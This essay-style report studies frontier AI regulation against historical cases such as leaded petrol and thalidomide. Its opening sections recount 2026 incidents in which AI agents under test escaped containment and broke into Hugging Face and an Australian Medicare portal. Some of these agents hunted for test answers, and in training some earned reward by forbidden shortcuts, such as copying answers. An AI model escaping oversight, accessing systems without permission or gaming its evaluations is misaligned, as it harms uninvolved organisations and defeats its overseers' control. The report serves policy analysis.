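Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing or training broke into computers belonging to uninvolved third parties. The known damage was tiny compared with the damage from leaded petrol. But the models were improving much faster than legislatures usually act, and many of the rules meant to control them were voluntary or not yet in force.

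### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws, and one of the models was running without the usual safety filters. The agents escaped the closed system meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, including roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to the test instead of solving it.

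They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests.

Hugging Face paid for the clean-up. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and bringing in outside investigators. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff then used a model they could run on their own computers. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports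 that OpenAI identified itself five days later.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In May, one of its teams saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The company later conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders did not know about the signals, so they could not have acted on them.

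OpenAI's investigation also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for successful results, which makes them more likely to repeat whatever they did to succeed. In some training runs, agents whose normal tools had failed finished the task in a forbidden way and still received the reward. One agent copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate, and the scoring system counted this as a success.

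### The Medicare portal and other breaches

Australia's case did less damage but took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and government staff read the email the next day. OpenAI sent this notification 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

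The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By comparison, hackers who broke into the insurer Medibank in 2022 took the personal data of about 9.7 million people. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more annoyed about the delay, and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

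After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three more cases (Fortune, 2026). It disclosed them on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reports that the earliest of the faulty tests took place in April, so one affected organisation may have gone more than three months without an explanation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was among the models involved, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

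Nobody outside the companies knows how common such episodes are. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of these may be harmless, since an "incident" can be an agent trying something forbidden and failing. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had made only 27 of those cases public.

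### Who pays for the damage

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for outside researchers to build security tools (TechSpot). OpenAI had not publicly agreed by late July (eWeek, *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*). This is close to the private bargaining that Coase described, and it was possible because there was one main victim and one known source. Australia could not have bargained over the Medicare breach during the summer because it did not know the breach had happened.

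On 29 September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, accusing it of "externalizing the harms" of its unsafe decisions onto outsiders (Lotz, 2026, in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group says it had to divert staff and money to the incident. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A California law passed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

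California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that it had created a public nuisance and competed unfairly. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the Hugging Face attack thoroughly and strengthened its monitoring, and that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every large developer has (Inc. Russia).

California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which would hardly change the behaviour of a company with billions in revenue. Courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger sums, but the order California wants, which would make OpenAI change how it tests its models, probably matters more than the penalties.

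### Data centres and electricity bills

AI also imposes costs on people through the electricity grid. In 2025 the independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, estimated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to one year's payments for reserve generating capacity. The estimate included data centres not yet built.

Only some of the effects data centres have on other people are externalities in the strict sense. When data centres bid up the price of electricity, other customers lose roughly what power companies gain, as with Pigou's canals and railways. But suppose a utility builds a $100 million power line for one data centre and the regulator lets it spread the bill over a million customers. Each customer then pays $100 for a line they do not use, and the data centre's owner has little reason to choose a cheaper site. Pollution from any extra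 fossil fuel power is also an externality.

American voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That month the Senate also voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, have federal regulators protect other customers from the costs of data centres.

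### How fast the models are improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It collects tasks in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and times skilled people doing them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

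METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months.

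Whether horizons double every four months or every seven matters a great deal to a legislature. Suppose a law takes two years from first draft to taking effect. At four months per doubling, horizons double six times in that period and end up 64 times as long. At seven months, they double about 3.4 times and end up about 11 times as long. A law written for models that handle one-hour tasks would take effect when models handle either 64-hour or 11-hour tasks, and legislators cannot know in advance which it will be.

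METR can no longer measure the best models properly because it has too few long tasks. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR cannot estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half. It is therefore unclear from this measure whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed down.

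Task length also doesn't measure harm. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and nobody is trying to stop the model. A model that could do a month of accounting without help might be harmless, while the Medicare breach happened during fairly ordinary research. The damage an agent does depends on which systems it can reach, whether anyone is watching, and how well outsiders protect themselves. Defenders can use better models too, as Hugging Face did. A 64-fold increase in task length therefore means that an agent can get further before a person needs to step in, but not that it will do 64 times as much harm.

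Some laws will go out of date faster than others. Several American bills apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one at the threshold today would need only a ninth as much in two years, and the bills would not cover it. A duty to report break-ins would not go out of date this way.

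### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for companies that make general-purpose models, which is an example of the pacing problem. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the new duties began to apply a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents.

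The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, when it gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to start that month, but an amendment delayed some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

The Act also generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, a gap that matters for break-ins like those of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was already a commercial model, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. It is unclear how far the Act covers such a case.

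### State laws

California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report critical safety incidents to state officials (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Illinois has gone a little further and will soon require developers to hire independent auditors.

| Law | When its main duties apply | Main requirement for frontier developers |
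|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois law | Not yet in effect | Hire independent auditors |

California defines critical incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that steals code from another company without injuring anyone might therefore not count. Under both California's law and New York's, companies report to the state, so neither law would have made OpenAI warn Australia sooner.

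Other states have tried and failed to pass AI safety laws. A Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent in 2026. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, the bill's Republican author unseated a senator from his own party.

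### Pauses and promises

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its closed environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the training continue for two hours before staff stepped in. OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model release planned for October.

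In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, that the companies should coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments should cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI has since announced a pilot that gives METR and three other groups access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI can still withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, and one of the groups, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

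On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but the accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

The companies gave something up to take these steps, and the pauses show that they can stop when they want to. But a company can easily withdraw a promise. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop developing models if its safeguards were inadequate. Voluntary commitments can also remove the pressure for a binding rule, as happened with leaded petrol once the Ethyl Corporation had accepted a voluntary limit.

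### What Congress might do

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills passed House committees over the summer of 2026, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with the strictest duties for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

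Much of the dispute is over whether states can add their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports, which the original bill would prevent. In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by 1 December. Trahan's outline would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

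Several rival bills use different policy tools. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the companies that build and run agents liable for hacking, which would help victims after an attack. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill, which critics said would override state laws and let companies pay the evaluators of their models. The company has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

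Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of public concern about AI. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. But Democrats will have only 56 seats in the Senate, and it usually takes 60 votes to end debate on a bill and 67 to override a veto. Any law will therefore need some Republican support, and much more if President Trump vetoes it.

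### The case against restriction

The Trump administration thinks new limits on AI companies would do more harm than good. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it called for removing "red tape", which it blamed for holding back economic growth (Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*). Slower growth would also hurt people outside the AI industry, including patients who might benefit from medical research.

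China is the other main concern. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters in September that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, and that companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and pointed out that the government already has considerable criminal and regulatory power over the companies (Roll Call).

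The administration also objects to a patchwork of state laws. A technology trade group counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends on his own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

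The argument about China has some force against a ban, which Chinese developers would not have to obey, but much less against audits and incident reports, which take up a small part of a large developer's budget. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own export policy. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

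Trump is right that the government already has some power over AI companies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. That was faster than any legislature, but companies cannot easily tell how to comply with a rule that officials improvise. The decision in June to let OpenAI's tests continue was the kind of judgement that companies make for themselves under self-regulation.

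### Early or late

Governments started regulating AI early compared with earlier technologies. The European duties for general-purpose models took effect less than three years after ChatGPT's release and 11 months before the attack on Hugging Face. Leaded petrol was on sale for almost half a century before there was any lasting legal limit on it. American states have also acted on AI before a disaster, whereas Congress passed the drug law of 1938 only after 105 people had died.

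The other view is that these rules do too little. Most require companies to publish plans and report problems, but not to meet a safety standard. Europe has postponed part of its law, the White House accord is voluntary, and the British and American testing institutes cannot require companies to submit models. No AI law in force in July 2026 would clearly have stopped OpenAI's tests.

Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the United States has built up "regulatory debt", their term for what accumulates when a government relies on laws written for other purposes instead of passing suitable ones. Congress never passed a general privacy law, for example, so AI companies developed in a market with few limits on collecting personal data. Using export controls to restrain Anthropic, or public nuisance law to sue OpenAI, adds to the debt. They want a new expert agency and warn against relying on an industry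 body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, because that body enforces federal law under a government agency's supervision, and the United States has no comparable law or agency for AI.

The comparison with debt is useful but one-sided. Old, general laws sometimes work well on new problems, as the settlement with Meta showed, and a new agency could take years to set up. Using nuisance law in the meantime seems better than waiting.

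Governments acted early on frontier AI, but so far they have obtained mostly information. This information is useful because a lack of it prolonged the harm from lead and may have prolonged the harm from social media. But it will reduce harm only if somebody uses it to stop a dangerous test, and in 2026 the companies still made most decisions about whether to stop one.

### The four dates so far

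| Date | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| First wide deployment | November 2022, with ChatGPT |
| First credible warning | June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| First binding rule | August 2025, the EU's duties for general-purpose models |
| Substantial end of the harm | Not yet; the recorded harm is small and recent |

The choice of warning is debatable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Chris Olah and other researchers, described how a system might earn its reward in ways its designers did not intend, or do damage while pursuing its goal. One example was a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it sees no mess. At the time, nobody had observed the harm outside a laboratory, but other specialists could check the reasoning. OpenAI's agents did something similar to the robot ten years later, when they searched for the answers to a test.

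On these dates, the warning lag was about minus six years and the decision lag about nine. The decision lag would be seven years if it ended when China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, but those rules mostly concern the content a model may produce. It would be ten years if it ended in August 2026, when the European Commission could first impose fines.

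## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the seven cases so far, the time from the first credible warning to the first binding rule ranged from 11 months for thalidomide to 47 years for leaded petrol. The table orders the cases from the shortest decision lag to the longest. Thalidomide represents medicines, and the social media column uses the contested 2017 warning.

| | Thalidomide | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Social media | Frontier AI | Carbon dioxide | Leaded petrol |
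|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wide deployment | 1957 | 1982 | About 1935 | 2006 | 2022 | About 1850 | 1926 |
| First credible warning | 1961 | 1974 | 1974 | 2017 | 2016 | 1965 | 1925 |
| First binding rule | 1962 | 1976 | 1978 | 2021 | 2025 | 1990 | 1972 |
| Substantial end of the harm | About 1962, for new births | No harm appeared | Expected 2040–66 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
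| Warning lag | 4 years | −8 years | 39 years | 11 years | −6 years | 115 years | −1 year |
| Decision lag | 11 months | 23 months | 4 years | 4 years | 9 years | 25 years | 47 years |
| Recovery lag | Under a year, for new births | None | 62–88 years | 5 years so far | 1 year so far | 36 years so far | 54 years so far |
| Producers | One maker and its partners | A few laboratories | A few chemical firms | A few large platforms | A few developers | 57 firms and states supply most of it | One dominant firm |
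| Substitutes at the time of the warning | Other sedatives | Waiting; safer strains | Cheap for spray cans | Poor while friends stay | Weaker models | Expensive | Alcohol, at a higher cost |
| Victims | Easy to identify | None | Hard to identify | Disputed | A few organisations | Worldwide, many not yet born | Hard to identify outside factories |
| Who controlled the evidence | The maker, then doctors | The researchers themselves | Universities and governments | The platforms | The developers | Mostly public scientists | The sellers, until the 1960s |
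| Reversibility | Injuries are permanent | An escape might have been permanent | Over decades | Unknown | Mostly, so far | Over centuries | Lost IQ is permanent |

A decision lag ends with the first binding rule anywhere, which may be small or made far from the harm. The lag for thalidomide ended with an American law, although most of the victims lived elsewhere, and the lag for carbon dioxide ended with Finland's very small carbon tax. A short lag therefore means that some government acted soon, but its action may not have been enough.

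### What goes with a short decision lag

Governments moved fastest where producers had little to lose from the first rule. Thalidomide's maker had already withdrawn the drug before Congress acted. Biologists briefly gave up some experiments, and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. The Ethyl Corporation and the oil companies had far more to lose. Cheap substitutes help partly because they reduce what producers stand to lose.

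Having a legal instrument ready also helped. Congress already had a drug bill before it in 1937 and in 1962, and NIH could attach conditions to grants it was already paying. In 1926 the Public Health Service could only recommend a limit on lead.

Independent evidence seems to help governments act in time, but it isn't enough. Scientists could study CFCs without a manufacturer's money or permission, whereas the sellers of leaded petrol controlled the research on it. Most climate science was public too, yet governments were still slow to act.

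Visible victims are neither necessary nor sufficient for prompt regulation. The first rules on CFCs and recombinant DNA appeared before anyone could identify a person injured by either, while West Germany delayed regulation even after thalidomide had injured thousands of children. Visible victims can also draw attention to the wrong part of a problem. After the deaths at Bayway, the industry could present lead as a danger only to factory workers.

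The number of producers does little to explain how quickly governments acted, since rules on lead came slowly even though one company dominated the supply of lead additive. Governments were also slow to act on carbon dioxide, although its harm is hard to undo. Early warnings did not guarantee quick action either. The warnings about lead, recombinant DNA and AI all came before wide deployment, and the first rules followed 47, 2 and 9 years later, respectively.

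### Ignorance and unwillingness

CFCs went unregulated at first mainly because nobody knew they were harmful. Unwillingness to act has held back climate policy since 1990 more than ignorance has, although the lack of cheap alternatives also contributed.

Leaded petrol is harder to classify. For most of those 47 years, officials could honestly say that nobody had proved harm to the public, but no independent researcher had looked for it. Intelligence tests already existed and chemists could measure lead in the body, so a cruder version of Needleman's study was probably possible decades before 1979. Social media companies could likewise have published their own experiments. When people could end their ignorance fairly easily but choose not to, the failure is mainly one of will.

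One more good study might have changed the decision on lead in 1935, but probably not the decision on carbon dioxide in 1995, so money spent on further proof there would have done little to speed up the remedy.

### The "Late lessons" volumes

The best-known larger collection of such cases is a pair of volumes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The first, published in 2001, contains 14 case studies, including ones on asbestos, ozone-depleting gases and the collapse of fisheries. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency told contributors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight.

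The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, tobacco smoke, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and many other cases. The editors chose the topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health scientists. They looked for contributors who had already studied a case extensively, gave them the same seven questions and had outside experts review the chapters. Some contributors had taken part in the disputes they described, as Needleman had with lead.

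In the nine historical health cases, the agency found more than enough evidence to justify acting much earlier. It also found companies that were slow and sometimes obstructive, and it stressed the value of independent research. The first volume's 12 lessons include monitoring health and the environment over the long term, examining a technology's claimed benefits as well as its risks, comparing it with alternatives, keeping regulators independent of interested parties, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern instead of studying a problem forever.

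These findings match much of the pattern in the table but don't independently confirm it, because lead, CFCs and climate change appear in both sets of cases. The agency also chose cases partly because they were safe to publish, and leaving out live disputes makes past decisions look easier than they were. Nick Meynen, an environmental campaigner, points out that the agency left climate change out of the first volume to avoid controversy over the whole report.

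### How many alarms were false

Most of the agency's cases are hazards on which governments acted too late. For the first volume, the agency also invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but found none suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation, most of them from a handful of books and reports.

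Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and then on journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 |
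| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

One of the four was a 1977 American rule that products containing the sweetener saccharin must carry a cancer warning. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to people. In another, American regulators went about 20 years without approving new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. The other two were government programmes. In one, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease that turned out to be much milder than the year before.

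The swine flu programme of 1976 did the most harm. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 people. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

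Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review shows that critics of regulation had compiled poor lists, but not how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 disputed cases are not a sample of all precautionary rules. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Assuming governments regulated all of these, as well as the 28 real risks and the 4 known false alarms, there were 64 regulated cases. False alarms make up 4 of them (6 per cent) if every undecided risk proves real, and 36 (56 per cent) if every one proves harmless.

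Some of the "real" risks are also doubtful. For example, the list includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the FDA regards as generally safe. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Hansen was also one of the volume's editors.

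The requirement that a government acted leaves out some harmful alarms. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, raised this in an article on Cambridge Network, citing the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. No government restricted the vaccine, so the scare does not count, but frightened parents left their children unprotected.

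A list compiled before the answers were known is a better guide to how often warnings are right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a test by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who took 31 public alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971, listed by another researcher in 1977, and checked them against later knowledge. Eighteen were valid and 13 were not. Alarms that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution turned out true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity an alarm received was unrelated to whether it was true. Mazur counted alarms, not rules, so his figures don't contradict Hansen and Tickner's, but they suggest that false warnings are common.

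### What a collection of disasters leaves out

A history of disasters alone doesn't show how often warnings are right or how much it costs to heed them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new technologies do serious harm, and that scientists warn about 40 of those and about 160 of the 950 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that 80 per cent of them followed a warning, and may conclude that governments should always listen, even though only 40 of the 200 warnings were right. If precautions always work, acting on all 200 would still be worthwhile as long as each precaution costs less than a fifth of the damage from a real hazard.

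Such collections also miss harms that somebody fixed quietly. In 1979, American manufacturers stopped using asbestos in hair dryers after news reports, without a ban. Engineers and insurers presumably remove many other dangers before newspapers report them. If so, the seven cases make society look slower than it usually is, because problems solved in six months rarely become famous.

A regulator can sometimes reduce one risk without creating another. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against deadly botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds. American officials kept nitrites legal but required bacon makers to use less of them and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within about a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the compounds.

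### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Restricting a technology can also harm people, as the delays to new heart drugs showed. Nuclear power is the most disputed large example. In a 2023 review of technologies that societies held back, the research group AI Impacts says that safety oversight raised the cost of building American reactors tenfold. Pollution from American coal power caused an estimated 23,600 deaths in 2004. If nuclear plants had replaced a tenth of that power and deaths had fallen in proportion, about 2,400 fewer people would have died that year.

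Hansen and Tickner answer that economics did more than fear to stop nuclear construction. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. This is good evidence against blaming the accident alone, and the tenfold figure seems to overstate the effect of regulation. But stricter rules were already adding to construction costs, so regulators were still partly responsible. Chernobyl showed that some restriction was justified. The American rules probably went further than the danger required, but it is much less certain how many plants utilities would have built without them.

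The two sides disagree about whether genetically modified crops are hazardous at all. Hansen and Tickner class them as undecided, and another chapter in the agency's second volume, which the Nature Institute quotes, warns that they could become a late lesson. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that food from these crops is riskier to eat than conventional food. Effects on farming and wild plants vary by crop, so it makes little sense to judge all the crops together.

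Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, is the usual example of the harm restriction can do. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, two decades after its invention, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children, so some may have died because of the delay. However, breeders also needed years to develop varieties that grew well, and nobody knows how many families would have eaten the rice.

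### Sunstein's objection and the replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Under such a principle, nobody may do anything that might cause serious harm until they have proved it safe. A country could not build a nuclear plant, because the reactor might melt down, or refuse to build one, because it might then burn more coal, which nobody can prove safe. Doing a little of each would carry some of both risks. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers, usually the new or vivid ones. A National Academies discussion of cautious risk assessment makes the related point that caution assumes officials can remove a hazard without creating a significant new one.

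Sunstein's argument succeeds against the strong version of the precautionary principle, which some campaigners have endorsed, but has little force against weaker versions. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes a range from weak to strong. The 1992 Rio Declaration, near the weak end, states the basic principle and limits it to cost-effective measures. The European Commission's version requires a preliminary scientific evaluation, measures in proportion to the level of protection sought, an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and a review as evidence improves.

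Philosophers have offered narrower rules that still constrain some decisions. Stephen Gardiner would guard against the worst outcome only when nobody can estimate the probabilities, that outcome is unacceptable, and people would lose little they care about by avoiding it. Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which a precaution fails if the same rule would forbid it. A ban on creating mirror bacteria passes both tests fairly easily because society would give up little, but a ban on nuclear power does not if the alternative is coal.

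Even with a careful definition, officials in practice must still decide how much evidence is enough. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European laws and court decisions and found that legislation followed the Commission's guidance inconsistently, although the courts did better.

### Technologies that societies declined

AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, looked for exceptions to the assumption that somebody will always build a profitable technology. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The project has investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives very rough estimates of what society gave up.

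| Technology | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering, mainly reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines sooner | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total |

Laws were only part of the reason for restraint. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of it to social norms, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked its entire reputation in medicine. Scientists have particular influence early in a technology's development. Most climate researchers avoided geoengineering until the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown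 more than twentyfold. Restraint can also reinforce itself, because engineers who build few reactors don't learn to make them cheaper or safer.

The main weakness is that a technology's benefit to society may not give any particular company a reason to develop it. An earlier vaccine would have helped the public greatly, but its makers might have sold about the same number of doses. AI Impacts itself says its biggest reason for doubt is uncertainty about who would have gained. It also found its cases by brainstorming and asking around, so it selected known refusals much as the European agency selected known disasters. The cases show that large societies can hold back a technology for decades, but not how often this happens. At least two of the three refusals may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

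### How much seven cases can prove

The cases show that sellers can control the evidence about a product for 40 years and that governments can restrict a product before anyone has identified a victim. But seven hand-picked cases cannot establish an average lag for new technologies or how much each factor matters.

Coincidence is a serious problem with only seven cases. If the seven are divided into fast and slow, and five yes-or-no factors are assigned to them by coin toss, the chance that at least one factor matches the fast-slow division, or its reverse, in at least six cases is about 49 per cent (1 − (7/8)⁵). The idea that governments act sooner when the first rule costs producers little fits these cases well, but it came from them and needs testing on others.

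Frontier AI is a partial test of the idea, because most of its rules have not yet been written. If the idea is right, duties to publish plans and report incidents should spread quickly, while binding powers to stop a profitable release should take much longer to appear. Most American state laws so far fit this prediction. The European Commission's power to order a model off the market is an early exception, and it will be stronger evidence against the idea if the Commission uses it on a leading developer.

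## Economic models of when to slow deployment

The seven cases show how long governments took to act, but not how long they should have taken, which depends on both the harm and what people lose by waiting. Economists have built simplified models of this choice, several of them about AI. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for setting a timetable.

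### The value of waiting

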